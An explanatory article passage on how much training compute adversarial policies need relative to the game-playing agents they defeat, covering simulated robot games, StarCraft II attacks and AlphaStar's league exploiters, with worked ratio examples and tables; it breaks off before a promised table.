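# Training compute of adversarial policies compared with the game-playing agents they defeat

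## What a compute ratio measures

An adversarial policy is a game-playing agent trained to beat one particular opponent. It wins with legal but often odd moves, and it need not play the game well. The best-known examples, built to beat Go programs, lose to human amateurs. The opponent, called the victim, has finished training, and its network no longer changes. Researchers have built adversarial policies against simulated robots, StarCraft II agents and some of the strongest Go programs, and in several cases the attacker needed only a small fraction of the victim's training compute. The compute ratio is the attacker's training compute divided by the victim's, and it depends a good deal on which computation is counted.

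Attackers and victims both learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that determines which action it takes in each situation. In a board game, the agent typically receives a reward only at the end, based on whether it won or lost.

Most strong game-playing agents train by self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play needs no outside opponents, and the opponents improve as fast as the learner does. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on drones that chase other drones, describes the usual method, in which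 one side freezes its policy for a while as the other adapts to it, and then they swap. A well-known problem with this method is that an agent can overfit to its current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, so some developers draw opponents from a pool of past versions.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker using a method they call victim-play instead of self-play. The attacker plays repeatedly against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

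### Why a fixed opponent is easier to beat

Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a single-player one for the attacker. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) formalize this for simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state *s* and both players' actions: T(*s*, *a*, *v*), where *a* is the attacker's action and *v* is the victim's. If the victim follows a fixed policy, *v* is drawn from a distribution that depends on *s* and does not change over time, so the victim can be treated as part of the environment, with transitions T′(*s*, *a*). The attacker does not know T′ in advance, but ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to find good actions in an unknown, unchanging environment. In self-play, the environment contains another learner, so a strategy that worked earlier in training may stop working.

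In game theory, the solution to this one-player problem is called the best response, meaning the strategy that does best against one given opponent. An equilibrium strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to throw each shape a third of the time. Nobody can profit against it, but it only breaks even against someone who always throws rock. The best response to that player is to always throw paper, which is quick to learn but loses to anyone who throws scissors. In practice, switching from one goal to the other can take only a very small change. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), which studies the board game Diplomacy, turned its equilibrium learner into an exploiter by letting only one side adapt while the other drew its moves from a policy computed beforehand.

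An attacker also needs to find only one type of position that the victim misjudges and a way to reach it, whereas the victim must correctly judge every position an opponent can steer it into. Self-play gives little practice in positions that neither copy would bring about. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) suggests that this is the source of Go programs' weaknesses, since playing an opponent with identical habits may discourage exploration. The paper offers this as the likely remaining explanation after ruling out another, but does not show it directly.

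There were decent reasons to expect the opposite. Wang and colleagues mention that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable equilibrium, and that self-play will already have found and trained away the easy exploits. Any player of a game as complex as Go must have some weak spots, but how much work it takes to find one is an empirical matter, and the attempt can fail. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained attackers against successive stages of a chess agent. They found an exploit for the agent after 50,000 training batches but none after 100,000 or more, even though the agent was never strong by the standards of chess engines. They explain that an attacker that never wins gets no information about how to win. They had done no tuning, so a better-prepared attack might have succeeded. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem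 with a curriculum in which their attacker first played early, weak versions of the victim, then later ones, and then the final version with increasing amounts of search.

### What goes above and below the line

Timbers and colleagues also give the reason for measuring training cost at all. A fine chess player that loses to one very clever line of play and a player that always resigns are equally exploitable, in the sense that a perfect opponent beats both every time. The difference between them shows in how much training an attacker needs before it wins. The compute ratio puts that cost in proportion to the victim's:

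r = attacker's training compute / victim's training compute

Tseng and colleagues define the *p*-level training-compute robustness of a policy as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins at least a share 1 − *p* of the games while using no more computation per move than the policy does. Dividing this by the policy's own training compute gives a ratio. Because the definition takes the minimum over every possible training method, an actual attack gives only an upper bound, and someone may later find a method that needs less compute. At a win rate of 50 percent the ratio cannot exceed 1, since one could train the victim again and let it play itself. A ratio near 1 at an even score is therefore unsurprising, but a ratio far below 1 at a high win rate is notable.

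The numerator can include the compute used to run the attacker's network and update its weights, as well as the compute used to run the victim, which has to reply in every training game. In the Go attacks, generating these games used the most compute. If the attacker started from an older attacker's weights, the numerator can also include the compute used to train those, as Tseng and colleagues' totals do. It can include runs that led nowhere, too. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim from different random starts and chose their settings partly by a random search over 100 combinations, but their headline compute figure matches the length of one run. For one badly configured run, Tseng and colleagues counted the 238 GPU-days it should have taken instead of the 703 it took.

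The denominator varies just as much with what is counted. It may cover only the final training run, or also the earlier runs whose weights or data fed into it, or the whole development programme, including experiments and abandoned designs. The crowdsourced training run of KataGo, the open-source Go program at the centre of the later cases, started from a network that its developer had trained privately. For the same KataGo network, Wang and colleagues give a lower bound of 15,881 GPU-days and Tseng and colleagues estimate 21,681, mainly because the latter assign more compute to the deeper search of the crowdsourced phase. Both figures start from what the developer calls the third major run, so neither includes the two before it. If a victim has trained against attackers to become more robust, one can also add the compute used to train those attackers to the victim's total, as Tseng and colleagues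 do.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a company trains a program to play a board game. Experiments and abandoned versions used 15,000 GPU-days, an early full-scale run used 4,000, and the final run, which continued from the early one, used 1,000. An attacker then beats the program in 90 percent of games. The attacker's last training run took 50 GPU-days, 40 for running the victim and 10 for the attacker's own network. That run started from an older attacker that had taken 350 GPU-days to train, and the developers had used another 600 on failed attempts.

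| Counted for the attacker | Counted for the victim | Ratio, at a 90% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its own network in the last run: 10 | The whole programme: 20,000 | 0.05% |
| The last run and the inherited weights: 400 | The final run and the run that fed it: 5,000 | 8% |
| The same, plus the failed attempts: 1,000 | The final run alone: 1,000 | 100% |

The attack, the victim and the games are the same in all three rows, yet the ratios differ by a factor of two thousand. The 8 percent figure uses the accounting closest to that of the Go studies. The 0.05 percent and 100 percent figures are lopsided because each counts wasted compute on only one side. No row suits every purpose, though. For an owner worried about someone who already has the older attacker's weights, the 50 GPU-days matter far more than any ratio. A ratio also hides scale, since 1 percent of 20,000 GPU-days is 200 GPU-days,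 more than half a year of work for one GPU.

### GPU-days, steps and games

The Go studies measure compute in V100 GPU-days, the work that one Nvidia V100 graphics processor does in a day, but few of the runs used that chip. Wang and colleagues trained on four other kinds of processor and converted by timing how fast each generated games. One day on an A6000 counted as 1.704 days on a V100. These conversion rates depend on the software as well as the chip. When Tseng and colleagues briefly used the newer H100 without tuning their set-up for it, a day on it yielded 0.369 times as much training data as a day on an A6000.

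Studies of simulated robots and StarCraft II count environment steps instead, where one step is a single move or tick of the simulated game. Step counts do not depend on the machine, but they measure experience, not computation. A step takes more arithmetic with a large network than with a small one. Wang and colleagues found that one evaluation of the big KataGo network takes nearly 50 times as many operations as one evaluation of the small type they used for their attackers. "Step" also has a different meaning in the Go papers, where a training step is one example passing through the network during learning, and the same example may pass through four times.

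Training can also be measured in games, but games differ in length, and a game against an opponent that searches deeply takes far more compute than a game against one that moves immediately. Wang and colleagues' strongest attacker used about 14 percent of its victim's compute but under 2 percent of its victim's games, so the choice of unit alone changed the ratio sevenfold. Converting steps or games to GPU-days requires the network sizes, simulator speed, amount of search and hardware, and published reports seldom include all of these. A table can list ratios in steps alongside ratios in GPU-days, but small differences between them are not meaningful.

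### Win rate, search and access

A compute ratio means little without the attacker's win rate, the share of test games it wins against the fixed victim. Both rise during training, but not evenly. Late in its training, one Go attacker nearly doubled its compute and gained less than two percentage points of win rate against the same opponent. The number of test games also matters. An attacker that wins 36 of 50 games has a win rate of 72 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 58 to 84 percent. With 720 wins in 1,000 games, the interval narrows to roughly 69 to 75 percent. It also matters how often a harmless opponent would have won. In one of the robot games of Gleave and colleagues, opponents that moved at random or not at all won 30 to 50 percent of the time.

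For Go programs, the adversary's win rate depends on how much the victim searches. KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations before the program chooses a move. The number of positions it examines per move is its number of visits. With one visit, the program does no search and plays directly from the network's output. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays at the level of a weak professional without search and better than any human above about 128 visits.

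More visits raise the numerator in two ways, by making the victim harder to beat and by increasing the compute needed for every training game against it. In Go, Timbers and colleagues observed that their attacker took significantly longer to find its exploit as they gave the victim more search. The ratio r doesn't include the attacker's own search at playing time, so Tseng and colleagues cap that search in their definition and Wang and colleagues track it separately, to exclude attacks that consist of searching longer than the opponent.

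A compute ratio depends heavily on how much access the attacker has to the victim. With white-box access, the attacker has the victim's weights, so it can copy the victim and win half the games without any training, which makes the ratio zero. With gray-box access, which the Go attacks assume, it can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read the weights. With black-box access, as in the robot experiments, it sees only the victim's moves. Anyone who downloads an open-source program has at least gray-box access to it, but most people who play against an agent online have only black-box access.

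The attacker may also not know what reward the victim was trained on. This matters when several parties have goals that only partly conflict, but not in a two-player zero-sum game, where the attacker's reward is the victim's with the sign reversed. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers attackers without this knowledge and has to build a substitute reward from the various ways the victim could fail.

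A victim query is one evaluation of the victim's network or one move obtained from it. Gleave and colleagues allowed their attacker unlimited queries. In the Go attacks, the victim's network is queried when the victim chooses its own moves and when the attacker predicts the victim's replies during its search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about 300 of the 600 visits the attacker uses per move run the victim's network. So against a victim that does not search, the victim's move takes one query and the attacker's next move takes about 300. An attack with a low compute ratio can therefore use an enormous number of queries. This hardly matters to someone who has a copy of the victim, but someone who reaches it only through a service would have to pay for the queries, and the operator might notice them.

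### Telling an exploit from a better training method

An agent can beat one trained with far more compute without exploiting a weakness in it. KataGo, for example, beat ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, after only 513 V100 GPU-days of training because its methods were far more efficient. The compute ratio alone would make this look like a very effective attack, but KataGo was the stronger player overall and went on to beat nearly every other opponent too.

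Wang and colleagues therefore look for non-transitivity. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. An exploit breaks this pattern because the attacker beats the victim and the victim beats ordinary players, but ordinary players beat the attacker. In Go, the ordinary players can be human amateurs. Gleave and colleagues had no amateur players to test against their robots, so they used a copy of the victim that could not see its opponent. This blinded copy did worse than the original against normal opponents but beat the attacker.

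The result is more convincing when the third player is weak. If the attacker loses to an amateur whom the victim would easily beat, its wins can hardly come from general skill. Losing to a world champion proves little, since nearly everybody does. An attacker can pass this test and still have needed more compute than its victim, as happened when Tseng and colleagues attacked a lightly trained Go network with an agent descended from a training campaign that used much more compute.

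## Attackers trained against simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent moves a jointed body by choosing how hard to drive each joint. Trapit Bansal and colleagues had designed several two-player games for such bodies, trained agents to play them, and in 2018 released the agents' weights as an "agent zoo". Gleave and colleagues used eleven of these agents, playing four games, as victims.

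In Kick and Defend, one humanoid robot takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. The goalkeeper wins if it keeps the ball out without straying too far from the goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle in a round arena, and a wrestler wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the wrestlers have four legs. The attacker plays the goalkeeper, the blocker or one of the wrestlers.

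Each agent's network receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of the other robot's joints. An attacker that touches neither the victim nor the ball can therefore affect the victim only through the joint positions that the victim observes.

Bansal and colleagues trained the agents in pairs by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million environment steps. Each agent practised against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues considered the results state of the art.

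### Twenty million steps

Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker, a new network, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. The attacker received a reward only when a game ended, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Bansal's agents, by contrast, had also received rewards during play early in their training, which makes the first skills easier to learn.

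Each training run lasted 20 million steps, because further training gave diminishing returns, and took about eight hours on four cores of a server processor. That is 1.5 percent of the steps used to train the longest-trained victims and 2.9 percent for the shortest-trained ones, consistent with the paper's figure of less than 3 percent. The victim has to move at every step, so a run also uses about 20 million victim queries. Both sides train in the same simulator, and the victims' networks are small, so the ratio in compute is probably close to the ratio in steps.

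The final win rates are those of the best of five attackers trained against each victim, so one could count the training of all five. Together they took 100 million steps, or 7.4 to 14.7 percent of the victim's training. If each of the 100 trials in the search for settings also ran for the full 20 million steps, the search took 2,000 million steps, more than the training of any single victim. Spread over eleven victims, that would add about 180 million steps each and raise the ratio to between 21 and 41 percent. But anyone who reuses the published settings can skip the search, and Bansal and colleagues presumably did some tuning that is not included in the victims' 680 to 1,360 million steps.

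### Winning from the floor

The clearest success came in You Shall Not Pass, where the attacker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the zoo's own blocker against the same runner. The attacker never stands up but lies on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which only has to get past it, falls over without any contact.

The attackers playing goalkeeper also never stood up, and they won more often than the ordinary goalkeepers against most of the three kickers. But random or motionless opponents already win 30 to 50 percent of the time in this game, so not all of the attackers' wins can be credited to their training. In the other three games, such opponents win less than 1 percent of the time.

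A sumo wrestler that lies down loses at once, so in Sumo Humans the attackers learned to kneel stably in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle the kneeling attacker in 88 percent of games. Against the other two victims, the attackers won 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than the best ordinary wrestler from the zoo. In Sumo Ants the attack mostly failed.

The wrestling results also depend on a change to the rules. In Bansal's version, a game is a draw if a wrestler falls before its opponent has touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss for the wrestler that fell, because otherwise an attack that works without contact could at best draw.

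"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" attributes the ants' resistance to the attacker having less of the victim's input to manipulate. An opposing ant's joint positions take up 15 numbers in that input, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. This fits the results, but a four-legged body is presumably also harder to unbalance than a two-legged one, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

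### When the victim cannot see its opponent

Blinded copies of the victims help show whether the attackers won by confusing their victims or simply by getting in the way. Gleave and colleagues made these copies by fixing the victim's view of its opponent at the opponent's typical starting position. In You Shall Not Pass, the sighted runner lost 47 percent of games to the ordinary blocker and 86 percent to the attacker. The blinded runner lost 78 percent to the ordinary blocker but won 99 percent against the attacker.

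Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) reran the attack on the robots and repeated this test in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, a paper whose main target was StarCraft II. When victims could not see the attacker, the share of games they won or drew rose from roughly half to 97 percent in both Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, but only from 65 to 68 percent in Sumo Humans. Confusion therefore seems to explain the goalkeeper's and the blocker's wins much better than the wrestler's. A kneeling wrestler may just be hard to topple, whether or not the victim can see it.

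Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of the victims' networks during games against a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to it, and calculated how probable the model made the activity in other games. Games against the attacker produced the least probable activity. Games against a randomly moving opponent produced activity almost as improbable, yet random opponents almost never win at sumo or You Shall Not Pass. Facing an unfamiliar opponent is evidently not enough to make a victim lose, and training has to find the particular postures that do.

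The wins also show that self-play had not reached an equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues note that self-play may settle at a point where no small change helps either player, even though a large change would. Their attacker starts from a random policy, probably far from that point, so they expect it to find weaknesses that the agents trained against each other would not.

### Retraining the victim

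Gleave and colleagues tried the obvious defence of training the victim further against the attacker that beat it. They did this with the runner in You Shall Not Pass, using the same training procedure as for the attack. One copy of the runner trained only against the attacker, while a second faced either the attacker or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game. The attacker's win rate fell from 87 percent to around 10 against both copies. The first copy forgot how to play the ordinary blocker. The second did better but still lost to that blocker in 57 percent of games, up from 48 before the extra training.

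The researchers then repeated the attack on both repaired runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner, which they had never trained against. Unlike the first attacker, they lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner.

The repair took about 40 million steps, half to train the attacker the victim practised against and half for the extra practice. Adding these steps to the victim's training lowers the ratio for the second attack from 1.5–2.9 percent to 1.4–2.8 percent. Gleave and colleagues note that the second attacker could no longer win by confusing the runner and had to interfere with it physically. They think that many rounds of retraining against a growing pool of opponents might give broader protection, though one round in one game can't show whether it would.

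### Later attacks on the same agents

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that PPO gives an attacker too little guidance because it isn't designed to look for an opponent's weaknesses. They train the attacker both to win and to change the victim's next move a lot while changing the victim's input only a little.

Pursuing that goal takes two more networks, one that learns to imitate the victim by predicting its move from its input, and one that predicts the victim's next input. A further calculation estimates how much the victim's move depends on the attacker's body at each moment, and the second goal gets more weight when the dependence is strong. This weighting accounts for the gain. In You Shall Not Pass, the new method won about 60 percent of games with these weights, about 40 percent with weights based on random numbers,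 and roughly 50 percent with a constant weight, which was about as often as plain PPO.

The new attack also took fewer steps to reach a 50 percent win rate, 11 million compared with about 20 million for plain PPO. That is 0.8 to 1.6 percent of the steps used to train Bansal's agents. The reduction in compute must be smaller than the reduction in steps, because the attacker also has to train the extra networks. Wu and colleagues also attacked a victim they had trained themselves in a simulated version of Pong. The new method won 100 percent of games, compared with 90 percent for plain PPO, and reached a 50 percent win rate after 1.0 million steps instead of 1.3 million.

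A 50 percent win rate is a modest target in You Shall Not Pass, where the zoo's blocker wins 47 percent of games. The attacker needs far less training to match this blocker, which trained for at least 680 million steps, but at 50 percent it does not yet dominate the runner.

The 50 percent win rate for plain PPO is also far below the 86 percent that Gleave and colleagues report for the same method, game and victim. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to random starting conditions. They averaged over eight runs, while the 86 percent comes from the best of five. In You Shall Not Pass, a typical run therefore uses 1.5 to 2.9 percent of the victim's training steps and wins about half its games. An attacker who trains five times and keeps the best run wins 86 percent. The best run alone uses under 3 percent of the victim's steps, but all five together use 7.4 to 14.7 percent.

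Wu and colleagues build an imitation of the victim, but this does not reduce the number of victim queries per step. The attacker plays all its training games against the real victim, and the imitation learns from those same games, so 11 million steps still mean 11 million queries. The attack needs more information than the original one, because the attacker must know the victim's input as well as its moves. It does not need the victim's weights, since win rates stayed about the same when Wu and colleagues replaced the imitation with the victim's actual network.

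*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) instead uses imitation to predict the victim's next move at each step, and gives the attacker this prediction as part of its input. The imitator learns alongside a second network trained to distinguish its moves from the victim's real ones, and improves by making them harder to distinguish. In the stronger of two versions, the imitator is also rewarded when the attacker does badly, so the attacker prepares for a somewhat better player than the one it will face.

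Like Wu and colleagues, Bui and colleagues train against the real victim throughout. The imitator needs access to the state of the game and the victim's moves. The attacker also needs access to the victim's reward, because it learns to maximise the difference between its own reward and the victim's. Bui and colleagues took this idea from Guo and colleagues, along with a longer run of 35 million steps. That run equals 2.6 to 5.1 percent of the victims' training and requires 35 million victim queries.

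The table gives the win rates that Bui and colleagues measured over 1,000 games. The figures in brackets count draws as well as wins.

| Game | Zoo opponent | Attack of Gleave and colleagues | Attack of Bui and colleagues, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 89% (90%) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% (38%) | 56% (56%) | 67% (67%) |
| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 72% (87%) |
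| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 3% (80%) |

The largest gain is in Sumo Humans, where the attack of Guo and colleagues won 36 percent of games and the new one won 72 percent. In the other humanoid games, the attack of Guo and colleagues achieved much or all of the improvement without the imitator. It won 80 percent of games in Kick and Defend and 68 percent in You Shall Not Pass, one point more than the new method. In Sumo Ants, the attackers learned to play for a draw. Bui and colleagues explain that a wrestler in this game can usually force a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent, so an attacker that rarely wins can still stop the victim from winning.

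The original attack looks much weaker in the wrestling game here than in the paper that introduced it, which may be partly because of the rule about falling untouched. The 39% of Sumo Humans games that ended in draws could include many that Gleave and colleagues would have scored as wins.

Bui and colleagues also blinded the attacker instead of the victim, so that it could not see its opponent. In Sumo Humans, the original attack dropped from 22 percent to 0, while the stronger imitation attack only dropped from 72 to 66. The imitator could still see the game and pass on its predictions, so the attacker still had some information about the game. In Kick and Defend, the results for all five kinds of goalkeeper were the same to the percentage point with and without blinding. Either these goalkeepers ignore the kicker or the row was copied from one table to the other by mistake.

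Of the two successors, only the attack of Wu and colleagues took less training, reaching the same modest win rate as the original in fewer steps. The attack of Bui and colleagues won more often, but it used 75 percent more steps than that of Gleave and colleagues and required more information. The extra steps alone probably did not help much, since the original attack still won only about half its games in You Shall Not Pass when Guo and colleagues trained it for 35 million steps.

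Retraining gave mixed results in these studies too. The runner that Wu and colleagues retrained beat their attacker in more than 95 percent of games but won only 16 percent against the ordinary blocker. Bui and colleagues retrained their victims for 10 million steps against a mixture of the attacker and the ordinary opponent. Against the attacker, the kicker's win rate rose from 10 to 91 percent and the runner's from 33 to 88 percent, and both also improved against ordinary opponents. Victims retrained against the original attack did much worse against the new one, and the kicker won only 31 percent of its games. However, these tests used an existing attacker, and Gleave and colleagues had already seen a retrained runner hold off an old attacker and then lose to a new one.

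### How good the victims were

Gleave and colleagues compared their victims only with other programs. A match against a person would be hard to arrange, because people cannot easily control a simulated body joint by joint. The games still suggest that the victims were well below human skill. A person running for a finish line would not fall over because somebody was lying on the ground. A person taking penalties against a goalkeeper that never moves would score nearly every time, yet the victims in Kick and Defend failed in 30 to 50 percent of games.

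This makes the low ratios harder to interpret. They might reflect something general about self-play, or half-competent agents might just be easy to exploit. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because, in the chess experiment of Timbers and colleagues, the attack worked on an early stage of the agent and failed on later ones. The victims beat random and motionless wrestlers and blockers more than 99 percent of the time, but such opponents are easy to beat. Attacks on a superhuman program such as KataGo are a stronger test.

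## Attackers and exploiters in StarCraft II

Agents that play StarCraft II, a strategy game by Blizzard, vary widely in skill. Some research agents play simplified versions of the game, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played the full game and outranked 99.8 percent of the human players on Blizzard's European ladder.

The compute figures for attackers and exploiters come from two kinds of experiment. Some researchers trained an attacker against a finished agent, as in the robot studies. AlphaStar's developers trained exploiters alongside AlphaStar so that it could learn from losing to them. An exploiter also looks for weaknesses, but its victim keeps learning, so the exploiter's training compute doesn't measure how much is needed to beat the finished agent.

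In the full game, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Both players act at the same time, and neither sees the whole map. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions.

### A home-made victim on a small map

Guo and colleagues trained their own victim because the seven opponents built into the game follow hand-written rules. They trained two agents with PPO until each won more than 94 percent of its games against every built-in opponent. One became the victim and the other served as an ordinary opponent for comparison. Both agents played Zerg, one of the game's three races, on a small training map, and chose from 165 ready-made actions that each combine several basic commands. Training on a full-size map would have taken too much compute, since another team had needed about two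 days and more than 3,000 processors to train an agent on one.

Beating the built-in opponents is a fairly weak test of skill. The earliest version of AlphaStar, trained only to copy human games, beat the built-in "Elite" opponent in 96 percent of games and ranked above 84 percent of human players. The final version's rating was more than 2,300 points higher, a gap that leaves the weaker side practically no chance of winning. Nobody knows how the agent that Guo and colleagues attacked would rank among human players, because people do not play on its map or with its simplified controls.

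In StarCraft, more than in the robot games, an attacker can raise its own reward without harming the victim, because agents receive rewards during play for killing enemy units and collecting resources. Guo and colleagues therefore used the difference between the two sides' rewards as the objective, which Bui and colleagues later borrowed. The attacker does not need to know the victim's network or observations.

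Averaged over six runs, the new attack won 98 percent of games, compared with 31 percent for plain PPO. This gap overstates the new method's advantage, because plain PPO was also learning from the in-game rewards, which it did not do in the robot attacks of Gleave and colleagues. When Guo and colleagues removed the in-game rewards from StarCraft, plain PPO also won 98 percent, but it needed about 1.6 million training iterations, compared with about 0.8 million for the new attack with those rewards. The new method also trains an extra network, which made it about 1.4 times slower on the robot games. If the same holds in StarCraft, halving the iterations saves roughly 30 percent of the compute.

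A third option, suggested by a reviewer of the paper, is to ignore the attacker's own reward and only minimise the victim's. An attacker trained this way never won or drew a game. Guo and colleagues explain that the players start in opposite corners, so by the time the attacker finds the victim's base, the victim already has an army. To interfere, the attacker must first build its own economy.

The attacker's win rate levelled off by 1.05 million iterations. The paper does not define an iteration, though it is probably one environment step. More importantly, Guo and colleagues do not report how long the victim trained, so the compute ratio cannot be calculated. The only training length they give for the StarCraft victim is for retraining it against a mixture of the attacker and ordinary play, which took about 2.2 million iterations, about twice as many as the attack. After retraining, the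 victim won or drew 89 percent of its games against the attacker, up from 2 percent.

### Exploit or better player?

The attacker may simply have been the stronger player. When Guo and colleagues hid it from the victim's view, the victim drew more often, but its win rate rose only from 1 to 4 percent. Hiding the weaker attacker, which was trained with plain PPO, raised the victim's win rate from 18 to 65 percent. That attacker seems to have won largely by confusing the victim, as the goalkeepers and blockers did in the robot games, while the stronger one did not depend on this.

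The attacker also did well against agents it had not trained against. The best of the six attackers avoided defeat in 98 percent of games against its victim and in 92 percent against the other PPO agent. In the robot game You Shall Not Pass, the corresponding figures were 89 and 60 percent. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker against a mediocre agent that had done less self-play, and it won 90 percent of its games against the fully trained victim. Someone who can build a weaker agent of the same kind can therefore train an attacker without querying the real victim.

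After retraining, the StarCraft victim won 83 percent of its games against the ordinary opponent, up from 46 percent. The retrained robots improved by at most seven percentage points. The StarCraft victim apparently learned something generally useful from its attacker, although half of its practice games were ordinary ones, which may explain part of the gain.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have won because its policy was stronger. But it also produced quite different activity in the victim's network than the plain PPO attacker did, which they take as a sign that it exploits a different and more serious weakness. Both explanations could be true, since a better player also punishes mistakes. Guo and colleagues do not report games between the attacker and the built-in opponents, which would have been an easy check for non-transitivity.

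### Bystanders in small battles

The StarCraft experiments in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of short battles with no bases or economy. A separate agent controls each of the victims' units, and these agents learn to fight together against an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. The attacker controls a few additional units that belong to neither army and do not harm the victims directly. It succeeds if the victims fail to win within the time limit.

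The table shows how often the victims won with and without the attack.

| Battle | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One Marine (a basic foot soldier) against one Marine | 100% | 4% |
| One Colossus (a large walking machine) against 30 Zerglings (small, fast creatures) | 100% | 10% |
| Eight Marines against eight Marines | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against the same ten | 96% | 0% |

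Neutral units had moved at random while the victims trained, so the mere presence of these units probably does not explain the losses. But the victims had only learned to beat the game's built-in AI in one fixed battle, so they are narrower than the victim of Guo and colleagues and hardly comparable with an agent that plays the full game.

Each attacking unit sees only its own surroundings, and the attacker never sees the victims' networks, observations or rewards. It learns the result and the victims' condition only when the battle ends. A neural network with a memory of earlier steps learns to divide the final result into a reward for each step, so the attacker gets feedback throughout the battle.

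On the map with eight Marines a side, two attacking units needed 2 million episodes of training with this reward, compared with 18 million with the reward that earlier attacks had used. An episode is a whole battle in which each of the eight victims picks a move at every step. Even if a battle lasted only ten steps, 2 million of them would require 160 million victim queries, eight times as many as in one of Gleave and colleagues' training runs. The researchers do not report how long the victims trained, so the compute ratio cannot be calculated for this attack either. But the ninefold difference in episodes shows how much the training an attack needs can depend on the attacker's method when the victim stays the same.

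Attackers learned faster in battles that were harder for the victims. A team that barely wins probably has little room for error, so a small disturbance is enough to make it lose.

The defences helped only partly. After retraining on one of the harder maps, the victims won 80 percent of battles under attack, up from none, but their win rate without an attack dropped from 95 to 35 percent. In the one-Marine battle, the researchers also tried PATROL, which retrains a victim against attackers in a way meant to preserve its normal play. The protected victim won 82 percent of battles under attack, but only 38 percent when the researchers trained new attackers and changed their number.

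### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar is a much stronger agent than either of these victims. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its training. Separate networks, one for each race, first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games between people in the top 22 percent of players. Reinforcement learning then improved these networks in a league, a growing collection of agents that play each other. The learning agents periodically add frozen copies of themselves, called players, which remain in the league as opponents.

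The league contains three types of learning agent. Main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to keep. A main agent plays 35 percent of its games against current main agents and 50 percent against past players of every type, which are chosen more often if they tend to beat it. The remaining 15 percent are against old main agents that it can no longer beat and old main exploiters that still often beat it. If there are none, it plays those games against current main agents too. It adds a copy of itself to the league every 2 billion steps, and the developers never reset it.

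Main exploiters target only the main agents. If a main exploiter wins less than 20 percent of its games, it plays some games against earlier versions of the main agents, which it has a better chance of beating and can learn more from. Wang and colleagues later used a similar curriculum in their attack on KataGo. A main exploiter's run ends when it beats all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or after 4 billion steps if it doesn't. It then adds a copy of itself to the league and restarts from the network trained to imitate human players.

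League exploiters train against every past player to find weaknesses that all the players share. A league exploiter adds a copy of itself to the league when it beats all past players in more than 70 percent of games, or after 2 billion steps. It then has a 25 percent chance of being reset to the imitation network.

The resets prevent exploiters from turning into good all-round players. A reset exploiter can spend its whole run on one odd strategy, even if that strategy would fail against anyone else. Counting only win rates of 70 percent or more, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 that involved only main agents. Main agents are a minority of the players, so fewer cycles are possible among them, but this cannot account for a 15,000-fold difference. If one player in five were a main agent,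 about one in 125 possible trios would consist only of main agents.

### What an exploiter spent between resets

For each of the three races, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, making twelve agents. Each trained for 44 days on 32 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. That is 1,408 TPU-days per agent and 16,896 for the league. Each agent also needed about 150 processors with 28 cores each to run 16,000 games at once.

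Vinyals and colleagues do not report the compute used by a single exploiter run, but it can be estimated from their figures. Each agent's learning hardware processed about 50,000 steps per second, or about 190 billion steps in 44 days. At this speed, a main exploiter would reach its limit of 4 billion steps in just over 22 hours.

The system used each piece of game data twice, and it is unclear whether the limit counts the reuse. If the limit counts only new data, the exploiter has twice as long. The table gives both versions, and its percentages are shares of the main agent's 44 days.

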